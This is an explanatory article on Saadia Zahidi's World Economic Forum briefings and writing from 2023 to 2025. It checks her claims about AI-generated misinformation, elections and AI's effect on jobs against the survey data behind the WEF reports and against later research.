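# Saadia Zahidi on AI risk and jobs: her press briefings and interviews, 2023 to 2025

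## Who is Saadia Zahidi, and what was she presenting to the press?

Saadia Zahidi is a managing director of the World Economic Forum (WEF), the Geneva-based organisation that gathers political and business leaders in Davos, Switzerland, each January. From 2023 to 2025 she was one of the people who presented two of its reports to the press. The Global Risks Report comes out shortly before the Davos meeting and ranks global risks by how severe surveyed experts expect them to be. The Future of Jobs Report comes out about every two years and covers how large employers expect jobs and skills to change over roughly five years. Generative AI, which produces text, images, audio and video, became a central topic in both reports during this period, so journalists began to quote Zahidi on AI, often when she was summarising what survey respondents had told the WEF.

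Zahidi trained in economics and public administration, according to her World Economic Forum (WEF) staff profile, *Saadia Zahidi*. She sits on the WEF's managing board and heads its Centre for the New Economy and Society. She founded and co-writes the Future of Jobs Reports, so when she speaks about jobs, she is discussing her own project.

Her part in the risks report is less clear. Her current profile leaves it out of the list of reports she founded and co-writes, but an earlier World Economic Forum biography called her a co-author of "Global Risks". The team that produces it is part of her centre. In the 2023, 2024 and 2025 editions she signed only the preface, though the WEF lists her among the contributors to *Global Risks Report 2024* (2024). In the prefaces she thanks a separate core team for developing the report: Ellissa Cavaciuti-Wishart, Sophie Heading and Kevin Kohler in 2024,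 and Mark Elsner and Grace Atkinson in 2025. It seems likely that she was responsible for the report and introduced it, and that others did most of the drafting.

### From a survey to a ranking of risks

The ranking comes from the Global Risks Perception Survey, which the WEF ran each autumn. *The Global Risks Report 2024* (World Economic Forum, 2024) draws on answers from 1,490 people in academia, business, government, international bodies and civil society, collected between 4 September and 9 October 2023. *The Global Risks Report 2025* (World Economic Forum, 2025) draws on answers from more than 900 people, collected between 2 September and 18 October 2024. The first group considered 34 risks and the second 33. To count as a global risk, an event or condition must be able to harm a significant share of the world's GDP, population or natural resources.

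Respondents estimated each risk's "likely impact (severity)" over the next two years and the next ten, and the WEF ranked the risks by severity for each period. Misinformation and disinformation (false information spread by mistake or on purpose, which the WEF treats as one risk) ranked first in the two-year outlook in both editions.

The WEF asked about the current year separately and in a different way. In the 2024 edition, respondents picked up to five risks that they thought most likely to cause a global crisis that year, and 66% included extreme weather. A year later they could pick only one, and 23% picked armed conflict between states, so the two percentages are not comparable. The current-year list for 2024 also had an entry for "AI-generated" misinformation and disinformation, but the entry in the two-year ranking did not mention AI.

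Respondents also chose among five descriptions of the world's outlook, ranging from "calm" to "stormy". In the 2024 edition, 54% chose "unsettled" for the next two years, which the questionnaire defined as some instability and a moderate risk of global catastrophes. Another 30% chose one of the two more pessimistic options, and that share rose to 63% for the next ten years. According to *Global risks "stretching the world's adaptive capacity to its limit," WEF warns* (Snape, 2024), Zahidi told reporters at the launch that about half of respondents saw the world on the brink of fairly severe risks. The wording is partly Snape's, but it is much stronger than the questionnaire's definition of "unsettled". Zahidi gave the ten-year share as "nearly 60%" and, immediately afterwards, as two-thirds.

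She also called the long-term gloom "quite different from last year". At the January 2023 launch, she had said that well over 80% of leaders expected ongoing, compounding crises, and that the figure fell to about 50% for the ten-year outlook. The 2024 edition offered different answer options, so some of the change she described may come from the new wording.

Marsh McLennan, which advises businesses on risk, and Zurich Insurance Group worked with the WEF on the 2023 and 2024 editions. In her 2024 preface, Zahidi thanked them for help "in shaping the themes and narrative of the report". Both companies sell advice on or insurance against many of the risks listed, so the framing should be read with some care, though there is no sign that either company altered the ranking. The WEF described the 2025 edition as exclusively its own product and thanked the two companies for their work on earlier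 editions.

A survey like this is decent evidence of what a large group of well-placed people feared at a particular moment, which has some value because such people help set the agenda at Davos and elsewhere. It does not measure how probable any of the risks is. The ranking also doesn't show how far apart the risks are, so the first may be far ahead of the second or barely ahead of it.

The rankings depend on who is asked. In the 2024 edition, business respondents saw biodiversity loss as a long-term worry, while those from government and civil society saw it as more immediate, and younger people ranked it much higher in the two-year outlook than older people did. A different mix of respondents could therefore produce a different order, and the panel shrank by more than a third between the 2024 and 2025 editions. Some risks were also renamed, with "cyber insecurity" becoming "cyber espionage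 and warfare" and "interstate armed conflict" becoming "state-based armed conflict". The three risks most relevant to AI (misinformation and disinformation, societal polarization, and adverse outcomes of AI technologies) kept the same names, so changes in their rankings are somewhat easier to interpret.

The survey has clearly missed at least one major risk. The WEF acknowledged in the 2025 edition that respondents two years earlier had overlooked armed conflict between states as a leading two-year risk, which now topped the current-year list. The results can also be out of date by the time they are published. The survey for the 2024 edition closed two days after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, so very few respondents can have taken the war in Gaza into account, although the report appeared three months into it.

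Zahidi cautioned at the 2024 press conference that the report "should not be seen as a crystal ball" (Global Reinsurance, 2024).

### From employers' plans to a job total

The jobs survey goes to people who are more directly involved in its subject. Since 2015 the WEF has surveyed chief executives and the heads of personnel, learning and strategy at leading global employers, according to the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025). For that edition it surveyed more than 1,000 employers, which together employ over 14 million workers in 55 economies. It asked how broad trends would affect jobs and skills from 2025 to 2030, and what the companies planned to do with their workforces in response. The payroll company ADP, the course provider Coursera and the recruitment sites Indeed and LinkedIn contributed further data, as Eco-Business' *Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025)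 noted.

The WEF uses such answers to calculate a net job change, the number of jobs employers expect to be created minus the number they expect to be lost. Its headline figure for 2025 was a net gain of 78 million jobs by 2030. That is more than five times the number of people who work for the surveyed companies, so it cannot be a count of their hiring plans. The WEF has to project these employers' expectations onto a far larger workforce, which magnifies any bias in the sample. Small firms and informal work, which employ many of the world's people, are poorly represented among "leading global employers".

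The total also reflects forces other than AI. In her preface to *The Future of Jobs Report 2025*, Zahidi (2025) put generative AI first among the forces reshaping work, alongside economic volatility, geoeconomic realignment and environmental challenges. Employers considered all of these when they answered.

Still, the jobs survey has one advantage over the risks survey. A personnel chief who expects to cut clerical posts may be the person who cuts them, while an expert who ranks misinformation first has little control over how much of it there will be. The jobs survey answers deserve some weight because they are partly statements of intent, even though companies revise their plans and five years is a long time to keep to one.

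### Who spoke for the WEF

Zahidi usually shared the platform, and press accounts sometimes don't distinguish between the speakers. At the January 2023 launch of the World Economic Forum (WEF)'s *Global Risks Report 2023*, she appeared with Carolina Klint of Marsh McLennan and John Scott of Zurich, and Adrian Monck of the WEF moderated. *These are the biggest risks facing the world* (Heading, 2023), the WEF's own write-up, placed the launch in London and quoted Zahidi on energy, food, the cost of living and climate, but not on AI. The WEF's video page for the report describes a "virtual press conference", which would fit a panel sitting in London with reporters following online.

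The same three people presented the next edition on 10 January 2024, with Yann Zopf, the WEF's head of media, moderating. Accounts disagree about the location. The Chartered Institute of Export & International Trade (2024) reported a press conference in Davos, while Snape, Global Reinsurance and a Thomson Reuters Foundation story placed it in London. The story, which Business Day ran as *WEF risk report 2024* (2024), quoted Zahidi "at a press conference in London". The WEF's advance notice, Heading's *Global Risks Report 2024* (2024), gave no location but listed a live stream at 10:00 Central European Time. London is almost certainly right. The Davos meeting did not begin until the following week, and a writer who watched the stream could easily have assumed that a report associated with the meeting was presented there.

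Commercial Risk's *AI-driven disinformation tops WEF's global risk list as elections loom* (2024) is the fullest record of who said what that morning. Klint warned that misinformation could call the legitimacy of elected governments into question. Zahidi said that synthetic content (AI-generated text, images, audio or video) was often unlabelled and reached a public that did not know the risks. Scott made the remark about technology's possible "dystopian consequences" that Global Reinsurance reported.

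In a CNBC story that CNBC Africa (2024) carried, Klint rather than Zahidi spoke to CNBC about AI and voters. Zahidi's two sentences in the story come from the WEF's press release. Bloomberg's April 2023 story on the jobs study did not quote her.

In January 2025, mostly other people presented the World Economic Forum's (WEF's) reports. The press release for the *Global Risks Report 2025* (2025) quoted Mirek Dušek, another managing director, and Mark Elsner, who ran the Global Risks Initiative, but not Zahidi. Digital Watch's *Global Risks 2025 / Davos 2025* (2025) does not list her among the speakers at the Davos session on the report, where a speaker listed only as "Mark", presumably Elsner, presented the findings. TRENDS's *Readying for jobs of tomorrow* records that Till Leopold, the WEF's head of work, wages and job creation, explained the new jobs report in Davos. Zahidi's absence from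 the risks release lasted one year. The WEF quoted her again in January 2026, alongside its president, Børge Brende, in the release that ran as Scoop's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026).

### Her appearances, January 2023 to December 2025

Most of her broadcast interviews came within days or weeks of a report's release. Hari Sreenivasan interviewed her about the 2023 jobs report in Amanpour and Company's *The Future of Jobs* (2023), on the American public broadcaster PBS. After the 2024 risks report came out, she spoke to the Indian channel NDTV in *Global Risks Report 2024 Out* (2024) and to Godfrey Mutizwa in CNBC Africa's *WEF* (2024).

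| Date | Outlet or occasion | With | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2023 | Launch of the Global Risks Report 2023, London | Carolina Klint, John Scott | Energy, food, cost of living, climate |
| 2 May 2023 | CNBC Africa | | Future of jobs |
| May 2023 | Radio Davos, the WEF's podcast | | Future of jobs |
| May 2023 | Growth Summit, Geneva | | Future of jobs |
| 15 May 2023 | PBS, Amanpour and Company | Hari Sreenivasan | Jobs, AI and the green transition |
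| 10 January 2024 | Launch of the Global Risks Report 2024, London | Carolina Klint, John Scott | Misinformation, elections, climate, the ten-year outlook |
| January 2024, the week before Davos | NDTV | | Global Risks Report 2024 |
| 11 January 2024 | CNBC Africa | Godfrey Mutizwa | Global Risks Report 2024, AI, Africa |
| January 2024 | Session at the Davos meeting | Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist | AI and jobs |

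A short search found no interview or briefing by Zahidi from 2025, and none from 2023 or 2024 with Bloomberg, the Financial Times or CNBC's main channel.

She also wrote under her own name. In *The future of jobs in the age of AI, sustainability and deglobalisation* (Zahidi, 2023), published on 3 May 2023, she argued that the future of work would be disruptive but "need not be dystopian". In January 2024 she published an essay in Time, *How to navigate an era of disruption, disinformation, and division* (Zahidi, 2024), on the findings of that year's risks report. An undated WEF dialogue on technology and jobs pairs her with Jeff Maggioncalda of Coursera, which sells the kind of retraining they discussed. Her own words for 2025 come from the prefaces to the two reports.

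## What did she say about AI-generated misinformation and polarization?

Zahidi made her main public argument about AI and misinformation in the second week of January 2024, at the London launch of the Global Risks Report 2024 and in an essay for Time. Much of what she said explained why survey respondents had ranked misinformation as the top risk for the next two years.

### Her argument

At the launch, she began by talking about how quickly people can produce synthetic content. She said that in many parts of the world nobody tags or watermarks it, and most people have not learned about the risks. She called this "a very potent mix". She said economic grievances would make it worse, and she expected "a very difficult combination going into elections". Snape and Commercial Risk reported these remarks in almost identical words, so the quotations are probably close to exact.

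Neither account reports her explaining how economic grievances help false stories spread. She came closer in her preface to the report, where she described frustration over conflict, extreme weather and living costs, and wrote that all this leaves "ample room" for misinformation in societies that are already weak. She made a similar point in the press release, reprinted in Insurance-Canada.ca's *Disinformation Tops Global Risks 2024 as Environmental Threats Intensify* (2024). The difference in emphasis affects how useful we should expect labels on AI content to be. They should help a good deal if misinformation spreads mainly because AI has made it easy to produce, but they will do less if the main cause is that people are already angry and distrustful, because lies made without AI will spread too.

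In the Time essay, Zahidi said more about polarization, arguing that it and false information can amplify each other. People in a divided society come to disagree about what is real as well as about politics, and false stories about a group can feed discrimination and violence against it. Several of her sentences closely match the report's chapter on false information, so it is hard to tell how much of the reasoning was hers. The World Economic Forum had some survey support for the argument. When respondents said which risks trigger which, they linked misinformation and polarization more strongly than any other pair. But the survey measured opinion, and it doesn't show that either one causes the other.

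The essay put the number of people voting in national or municipal elections over two years at nearly 4 billion, while the report had close to 3 billion. Municipal elections may explain the gap. But the lower figure seems to count whole populations rather than voters. The countries on the report's election map have a combined population of about 2.9 billion, and the entry for India, at over 1.4 billion, includes children.

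Zahidi also told reporters that adverse outcomes of AI technologies ranked low in the two-year outlook and much higher in the ten-year one. She took this as a sign that leaders were too absorbed by immediate crises to prepare for slower ones. The low rank may also reflect the survey's design, which spreads AI's harms over several items. A respondent who feared deepfakes would probably give misinformation a high score, and one who feared AI-assisted hacking would do the same for cyber insecurity. The World Economic Forum suggested something similar in the 2026 edition. Zahidi's essay fits this explanation too, since after misinformation she listed "other adverse outcomes of AI technologies", as if misinformation were one of them. The low rank is therefore weak evidence that respondents thought AI harmless in the short run.

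She insisted that the report was "by no means" a fixed prediction and that most of the risks were in the hands of decision-makers. She repeated the point in 2026, writing in her World Economic Forum preface that the report "does not offer predictions". Arab News' *Geoeconomic confrontation tops global risks in 2026* (2026) also quoted her calling it "an early warning system". But the 2024 report's chapter on false information did make a prediction, which later evidence can test. It stated flatly that synthetic content "will manipulate individuals, damage economies and fracture societies" within two years.

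### Checking her summary against the report

According to Snape, Zahidi said the survey had specifically spelled out misinformation and disinformation for the first time. Commercial Risk also described the risk as appearing for the first time ever. This is wrong as it stands. The World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2023* (2023) already ranked misinformation and disinformation 16th over two years and 11th over ten. The 2024 edition charts the risk's 15-place rise and does not include it in a list of seven newly added risks. The WEF had only moved it from the "societal" to the "technological" category, and later noted that it had joined the survey a year earlier.

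She may have been referring to the current-year question, which included an entry for AI-generated misinformation. The main risks listed for 2023 included nothing like it. If she meant that question, she was right, and the paraphrase failed to specify it.

To explain the jump from 16th to first, Klint pointed to the sudden accessibility of tools like ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, after one survey had closed and before the next. That seems plausible, but changes to the list of risks also contributed. Of the fifteen risks that ranked above misinformation in 2023, the WEF had dropped three, two of them about climate policy. The previous year's top risk, the cost-of-living crisis, no longer had its own entry in the two-year ranking. These changes would have moved misinformation up several places even if nobody had become more worried about it.

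Misinformation's lead was also moderate. On a scale from 1 to 7, respondents gave it an average severity of 4.7, compared with 4.2 for armed conflict between states, which ranked fifth. Sixteen percent of respondents gave misinformation the top score. The WEF noted that severity scores were lower overall than the year before.

Zahidi's figures for the general outlook were roughly right, but each combined two answers, "turbulent" and "stormy". "Turbulent" meant upheavals and an elevated risk of global catastrophes, while only "stormy" described catastrophic risks as looming. Just 3% chose "stormy" for the next two years, and 17% for the next ten. Computer Weekly's *Davos 2024* (2024) reported that 60% of the experts predicted catastrophic risks over the next decade, but the 17% fits that description better. In the 2023 edition, 20% had chosen the most pessimistic ten-year option, which described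 crises "leading to catastrophic outcomes". The wording of the two editions differs too much for a strict comparison, but the figures give little support to the idea that the most pessimistic group had grown.

### The rankings from 2023 to 2026

Each cell gives the two-year rank, then the ten-year rank. The ten-year ranks for 2025 come from the World Economic Forum's chapter on the world in 2035.

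| Edition | Risks on the list | Misinformation and disinformation | Societal polarization | Adverse outcomes of AI technologies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 32 | 16 / 11 | 5 / 7 | no separate item |
| 2024 | 34 | 1 / 5 | 3 / 9 | 29 / 6 |
| 2025 | 33 | 1 / 5 | 4 / 8 | 31 / 6 |
| 2026 | 33 | 2 / 4 | 3 / 9 | 30 / 5 |

In 2023 the polarization item also covered the erosion of social cohesion, and AI fell under "frontier technologies", which ranked 32nd and 18th.

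Misinformation stayed near the top after the 2024 elections, then lost first place in 2026 to geoeconomic confrontation, the use of tariffs, sanctions and similar tools against rivals. The short-term rank of AI itself barely moved, even as the technology changed rapidly. AI did enter the top ten of the current-year list for 2026, at number eight, though only 4% of respondents chose it.

Zahidi's prefaces follow these results fairly closely, and she seems to have mostly passed on each year's survey findings with some explanation of her own. Her 2023 preface mentioned polarization but not misinformation. In 2024 she gave misinformation as her example of an accelerating risk. In the 2025 preface for the World Economic Forum, she wrote that polarization was making misinformation worse and called AI-generated falsehoods a "formidable opponent" for anyone trying to stop them. In 2026 she mentioned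 misinformation alongside anxiety about AI's long-term effects, which rose more sharply between the two horizons than any other risk.

The WEF also runs a separate survey of more than 11,000 business leaders, who name the five biggest threats to their own country over the next two years. In 2023 they ranked misinformation first in India, but sixth in the United States, eighth in the European Union, 11th in Britain and Mexico, 18th in Indonesia and 22nd in South Africa. All of these places had elections coming. People asked about their own country were mostly less worried about misinformation than people asked about the world, though the comparison is loose because executives think of the economy first. The gap later narrowed. Risk & Insurance's *Business Leaders Elevate Social and Technology Risks Alongside Economic Concerns* (2025) reported that by December 2025 misinformation had entered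 the top five for executives in the G20 countries for the first time.

### The dispute over the ranking

Critics objected within days of the launch. The statistician Nate Silver wrote on 11 January 2024 that misinformation, as people now use the term, is not really a coherent concept. He compared blaming misinformation to blaming "the vapours" for an illness and ignoring the root causes. *Experts declare misinformation greatest threat in the world* (2024), a post on the conservative American blog Hot Air, quoted him with approval.

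The WEF's definition partly supports this objection. The survey described the risk as persistent false information that shifts public opinion significantly "towards distrust in facts and authority". This wording assumes that false information succeeds on a large scale, so respondents who accepted it rated how bad that would be, without addressing the harder question of whether it would happen.

UnHerd's *Beware the WEF's new misinformation panic* (2024) called the result an "elite panic", of a kind that recurs whenever a new technology lets more people take part in public debate. That history is relevant, but explaining why elites worry doesn't show whether they are right. The article also overstated the finding by saying the experts had called AI-powered lies the gravest threat to humanity, when they had ranked false information of every kind over a two-year horizon. Respondents from business,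 government, academia, international organisations and civil society all put the risk first or second, so no single group was behind the result, though the panel as a whole was elite.

Reason's *The World Economic Forum Is Begging You To Trust the Science*, a sceptical report from Davos, noted that misinformation had ranked above armed conflict between states and climate change. The respondents soon gave the sceptics some support by ranking conflict as their top risk for 2025.

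In a January 2025 episode of the WEF's podcast, host Robin Pomeroy put the criticism to two outside experts, asking whether the risk had been "overstated" (World Economic Forum, 2025). Azeem Azhar, who runs the technology publication Exponential View, questioned whether it was a technology risk. He tied it to geopolitics, crime and a media business in which trusted sources no longer reach people who get their news from social platforms. Ngaire Woods, dean of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, replied that citizens need shared information to have a say in how they are governed. She added that platforms make money from fear and anger.

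These points are reasonable, but they support a much broader worry than one about AI-made content. In that exchange, neither of them cited evidence from the elections that had just taken place.

### What researchers found in the 2024 elections

Researchers who looked for deceptive AI content in those elections found less of it than the WEF had led people to expect. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes. Political Misinformation Is Not an AI Problem* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 cases that WIRED had collected from elections around the world. For each case, they asked what the AI was used for and how much similar content would have cost to make without it. They found no intent to deceive in 39 cases. Where they did find it, they judged that people could have made comparable content cheaply without AI.

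In *AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2024), Sam Stockwell of the Alan Turing Institute counted 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes during the British general election and 11 in the French and European elections combined. He found no evidence that they had changed the results, but he found signs of damage to trust, including confusion over whether genuine content was real. Meta reported in December 2024 that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated during that year's major elections. Meta has an interest in reporting a low number, but the other two studies are consistent with its finding.

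These findings don't rule out an effect from AI. Counts of known cases miss whatever spread in private messages, a route the WEF had specifically worried about, and a slow loss of trust is hard to measure. Still, if synthetic content had been fracturing societies on the scale the 2024 report forecast, these searches should have found more. Zahidi's premises that synthetic content was quick to make and often carried no label hold up better than that forecast, but the inference from them to a large effect on elections was weak.

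Experiments published in 2025 suggest a different danger from the one she described, that chatbots can change people's political views through conversation. *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Hause Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots that argued for a candidate. In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and in Canada and Poland opposing voters shifted by about 10 points. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

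Participants in an experiment sit through a conversation that many voters would never start, so the effects outside the experiment are probably smaller. But this kind of persuasion works by argument and doesn't depend on anyone mistaking a fake picture for a real one. The 2024 counts also describe tools that are now more than two years old, which makes them a poor basis for forecasting later elections.

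### Labels, literacy and an "arbiter of truth"

In the Time essay, Zahidi proposed watermarking systems for AI-generated content, new laws on synthetic content, digital and media literacy for citizens, standards for responsible media, and ethical leadership. She did not rank these remedies or say who should pay for them.

According to Commercial Risk, Klint urged companies using AI to test and verify their systems regularly and to train their staff. Scott was more concerned with social media, where no editor selects what people see. He told the press conference that "some sort of arbiter of truth" was needed, without saying who that might be. In the report he was presenting, however, the WEF warned that governments could use the fight against false information to decide for themselves what is true, and cited people already imprisoned for online speech in Belarus and Nicaragua. In her essay,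 Zahidi mentioned that synthetic content could enable political repression, but not that laws against such content might do the same.

In its report, the WEF was also more doubtful about labels than she was. It pointed out that many labels are digital and invisible to people viewing the content, and that a fabricated video may still stir up anger even with a visible warning. It added that research on detecting AI content had far less funding than the technology that produces it. If half of the known political uses of AI were not deceptive, as Kapoor and Narayanan found, a label saying only that AI was involved would mark a good deal of harmless material. It would also miss every falsehood made without AI. Watermarks may still be useful, especially to journalists and platforms that need to trace a video's origin, but they are unlikely to do much for a public that already distrusts what it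 reads.

Literacy is the remedy with the most support in the WEF's material. In 2024 the WEF proposed teaching AI literacy in public schools, partly because a country can do this without others' agreement. In the 2025 survey, respondents saw more long-term potential in public awareness and education for addressing misinformation and polarization than for any other risks. The WEF also called for labelling in that edition, but conceded that watermarking standards were still being developed and would need common rules to work at scale.

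Woods wanted to go further and hold platforms responsible for what their algorithms promote. In the United States, that would mean changing Section 230, the law that shields them from liability for what users post. Her proposal has the advantage of covering false content however people make it. But it would face strong free-speech objections, and Azhar doubted that American politics would allow it in the following four years.

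## What did she say AI would do to jobs?

Zahidi gave her main account of AI and jobs in May 2023, just after the WEF published that year's Future of Jobs Report. She said employers expected more jobs to disappear than to appear by 2027, but she saw the weak economy as a bigger threat than AI. Transcripts from PBS and the WEF's podcast, Radio Davos, record what she said. She also spoke to CNBC Africa, but the page for *How AI will impact the future of work* (2023) has only an AI-written summary, with a warning that it may be inaccurate, so it is poor evidence of her wording.

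On PBS, she said that earlier editions had dealt with industrial robots, but concern had now moved to algorithms, "especially generative artificial intelligence". She named bank tellers, postal workers and secretaries as the people most likely to lose their jobs, and said that other fairly skilled, middle-class workers would also come under pressure. But businesses already using the technology had told the WEF that it mostly led to augmentation, where workers keep their jobs and do them differently.

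On the podcast, she said employers thought tasks were barely more automatable than three years earlier (World Economic Forum, 2023). They did not see physical work being automated any faster, but they saw more risk to coordinating, reasoning and communicating, which she linked to generative AI.

In both interviews she said the economy was a greater danger to jobs than AI. She told PBS that "the biggest threat to jobs" was the downturn then under way. She was a little gloomier about the technology in a written statement. ACS's *A quarter of all jobs will change within five years* quoted her as saying that advances in AI and other technologies risked "adding more uncertainty".

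### How the WEF arrived at a loss of 14 million jobs

For the World Economic Forum (WEF)'s *The Future of Jobs Report 2023*, 803 companies estimated how the make-up of their workforces would change by 2027. The WEF turned their answers into growth rates for each type of job, then applied those rates to employment counts from the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency. The resulting forecast covered 673 million jobs and predicted that 69 million would be created and 83 million lost, a net loss of 14 million, or about 2%.

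The WEF also adds the two figures to measure upheaval, which it calls churn. Churn here is 152 million jobs, or 23% of the total. It can be high even when the net change is small, because the new jobs may be in different occupations and places from the old ones. Zahidi gave PBS the two parts separately, as 12% of jobs declining and 10% growing.

The 673 million jobs are about a fifth of the world's 3.3 billion, counting informal work. The World Economic Forum warned that its results were not comprehensive and that the loss of 14 million jobs had "a high degree of uncertainty", though it described the loss as a contraction of global labour markets. Zahidi mentioned the 673 million on the podcast without this warning.

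Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. The WEF expected 26 million fewer record-keeping and administrative jobs, a group that includes cashiers. In the same chapter, it said data entry clerks, secretaries and bookkeeping clerks would account for over half of all expected job losses. Half of 83 million is more than 41 million, so the second statement must refer to a smaller total.

### Did the survey support what she said?

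Zahidi told PBS that 50% of companies expected generative AI to create jobs on balance, 25% expected it to destroy them, and the rest were undecided. On the podcast she gave much the same split for technological change as a whole. The survey question was about artificial intelligence in general. A copy of the report on Relayto shows part of the list of technologies that companies could choose from. The list included "artificial intelligence" and "text, image, and voice processing", but not generative AI. The remaining quarter also seem to have expected little effect either way, rather than being undecided.

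The companies answered in late 2022 and early 2023, when ChatGPT was at most a few months old, so few of them can have had much experience with it. The World Economic Forum wrote that it "remains to be seen" how generative AI would change which tasks machines could do. We should treat the 50% figure as a view of older kinds of AI, perhaps influenced by some early excitement about chatbots.

The split also counts companies, not the number of jobs each expects to add or cut. If two companies each hire ten people because of AI and a third dismisses a thousand, most of the companies have added jobs, but there are 980 fewer jobs overall. Zahidi concluded from the split that there was "still this net positive effect", but the split can't establish that.

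She also told PBS that past disruptions had always created more jobs than they destroyed. Her own report forecast a net loss of jobs, only the second such forecast in the series. The two statements don't quite contradict each other, since the history concerns the long run and the forecast covered five years and several causes besides technology. But the history is less comforting than she made it sound. A bookkeeper who loses a job at 50 gets little from jobs that appear twenty years later. In *The Technology Trap* (2019), the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey described how many British workers went decades without sharing in the gains of the Industrial Revolution.

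Her claim that the threat had moved from factories to offices holds up better, although the survey gives it mixed support. Robots were the only technologies that companies expected to reduce jobs on balance. But expected job losses were far larger in offices, with 26 million in record-keeping and administration compared with about 2 million among assembly and factory workers. Much of this office decline predated generative AI. Data entry clerks, secretaries and bookkeepers had been listed as declining in every edition since 2016. Zahidi acknowledged that forecasters had long expected some of these roles to shrink.

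The evidence for augmentation was thinner. Zahidi relied on conversations with businesses, while the WEF inferred augmentation from the slow pace of automation, since companies said machines did 34% of tasks, up from 33% in 2020. Her "one percentage point" was accurate, but such a small change is weak evidence about what a new technology will do. Augmentation also doesn't always protect jobs. If software lets four people do the work of five, and customers don't want more of what they produce, the employer may not replace the fifth when that person leaves.

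Her ranking of the downturn above AI matches the survey. For slower growth, the share of companies expecting job losses exceeded the share expecting gains by 44 percentage points. For new technologies, the share expecting gains was 36 points higher. These are again shares of companies, not jobs. The forecast looks worse now, because the global recession that 45% of the WEF's chief economists then expected didn't happen. According to FM magazine's *The future of jobs*, the WEF's next edition put global unemployment at 4.9%, the lowest since 1991. The 2023 forecast runs to 2027 and nobody has counted the jobs it covers, but such low unemployment is hard to reconcile with a shrinking labour market.

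### From a net loss to a net gain

The next two editions forecast large gains. The table shows the headline figures, in millions of jobs, since 2018.

| Edition | Forecast for | Created | Lost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2022 | 133 | 75 | +58 |
| 2020 | 2025 | 97 | 85 | +12 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 69 | 83 | −14 |
| 2025 | 2030 | 170 | 92 | +78 |
| 2027 | 2032 | 217 | 128 | +89 |

The World Economic Forum kept enlarging the workforce to which it applied employers' answers, so these totals do not reliably show how sentiment changed. It described the 170 million new jobs in the 2025 edition as 14% of employment, which implies a base of about 1.2 billion jobs, up from 673 million two years earlier. Expected losses rose from 83 million to 92 million but fell from 12% to 8% of the jobs covered.

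The wider coverage probably also brought in more of the work that employers expect to grow. In 2023 the WEF warned that its survey underrepresented organisations that employ many farm workers. In the 2025 edition, farm workers accounted for about 35 million new jobs, more than any other occupation and close to half the net gain.

The 2025 edition's forecast for AI was less positive than its overall jobs forecast. The World Economic Forum estimated that AI and information processing would create 11 million jobs and displace 9 million, and about 40% of employers planned to cut staff whose tasks AI could automate. Zahidi gave no job forecast of her own in her preface.

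The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2027*, the newest edition, came out on 3 December 2026 and draws on more than 1,500 employers. They now name AI as the trend most likely to affect their growth, whereas broader digital access ranked first in 2025. They expect AI to create about 19 million jobs and displace about 18 million by 2032. Before rounding, the net gain is 0.4 million jobs, on a base of roughly 1.5 billion.

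*One in seven will be left behind despite 89m net new jobs* (Gibson, 2026) carried press text that called AI's effect on jobs "moderately positive". *World Economic Forum projects 89 million more jobs by 2032* (Euronews, 2026) described it more accurately as "close to zero". Growing working-age populations account for a gain of 11 million jobs and climate and energy trends for 10 million, so the projected gain of 89 million is not evidence that AI creates jobs. Expected displacement by AI has doubled in two years, and the larger base explains only part of that increase.

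The estimate also shows that the 2023 split between companies was a poor guide to AI's net effect on jobs. Twice as many companies expected AI to create jobs as to destroy them, yet when the WEF modelled the number of jobs three years later, the gains and losses almost cancelled out. Expectations may have worsened in between, but it seems likely that counting companies had made AI's effect look too positive from the start.

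Employers have also come to share Zahidi's view that skilled office work was at risk. They expect the number of web developers to fall by 22% and software testers by 16%, whereas in 2023 most of the fastest-declining jobs were clerical. Web developers could move into full-stack engineering, which requires similar skills and which employers expect to grow. Cashiers face the largest loss, at 11 million jobs, and the survey has no similar occupation that is growing. Overall, 44% of the occupations most similar to a declining one are also declining.

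Gibson's headline overstates another WEF finding. Employers estimate that 64 in every 100 workers will need training by 2032 and that 14 of those are unlikely to get it. The WEF says this one in seven "risk being left behind", but it has not forecast that they will lose their jobs.

The WEF's press text for this edition quoted Sriram Gutta rather than Zahidi. It called Gutta head of the Centre for the New Economy and Society, a post that Zahidi's staff profile lists as hers. The World Economic Forum's *Annual Report 2025–2026* (2026) still listed her as a managing director in September, so she may have handed over the centre without leaving the WEF. No interview with her about the new figures had surfaced within two days of publication.

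### How earlier forecasts turned out

Nobody can properly check the WEF's job totals, because labour statistics don't record why a job appeared or vanished. The period covered by the 2018 forecast also included a pandemic that no employer had planned for. The automation forecasts are easier to test, because the WEF later asked companies how much of their work was done by machines.

The World Economic Forum's *Machines Will Do More Tasks Than Humans by 2025* (2018) put the human share of work at 71% and the machine share at 29%. Companies expected the machine share to reach 42% by 2022, as Education and Employers reported, and to pass half by 2025. In 2020 they lowered the 2025 forecast to 47%. By early 2023 the actual share was 34%, and companies now expected it to reach 42% by 2027, five years later than they had first forecast.

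The 2025 edition changed the question to allow for work that people and machines do together. Companies said technology mainly did 22% of tasks, and people and machines together did another 30%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the older series, but they don't suggest that machines had taken over most tasks by 2025.

All these figures are employers' own estimates, and "a task" can mean almost anything. Companies have consistently expected to automate much faster than they did, probably because it is easier to buy software than to reorganise work around it.

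### What AI has done to employment so far

Most broad measures show little effect of AI on the labour market. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. They found no significant effect of chatbots on pay or hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. Frey also said in June 2026 that AI was not yet having a major impact on the labour market overall, according to Xinhua's *Summer Davos weighs future of work as AI redraws career map* (2026).

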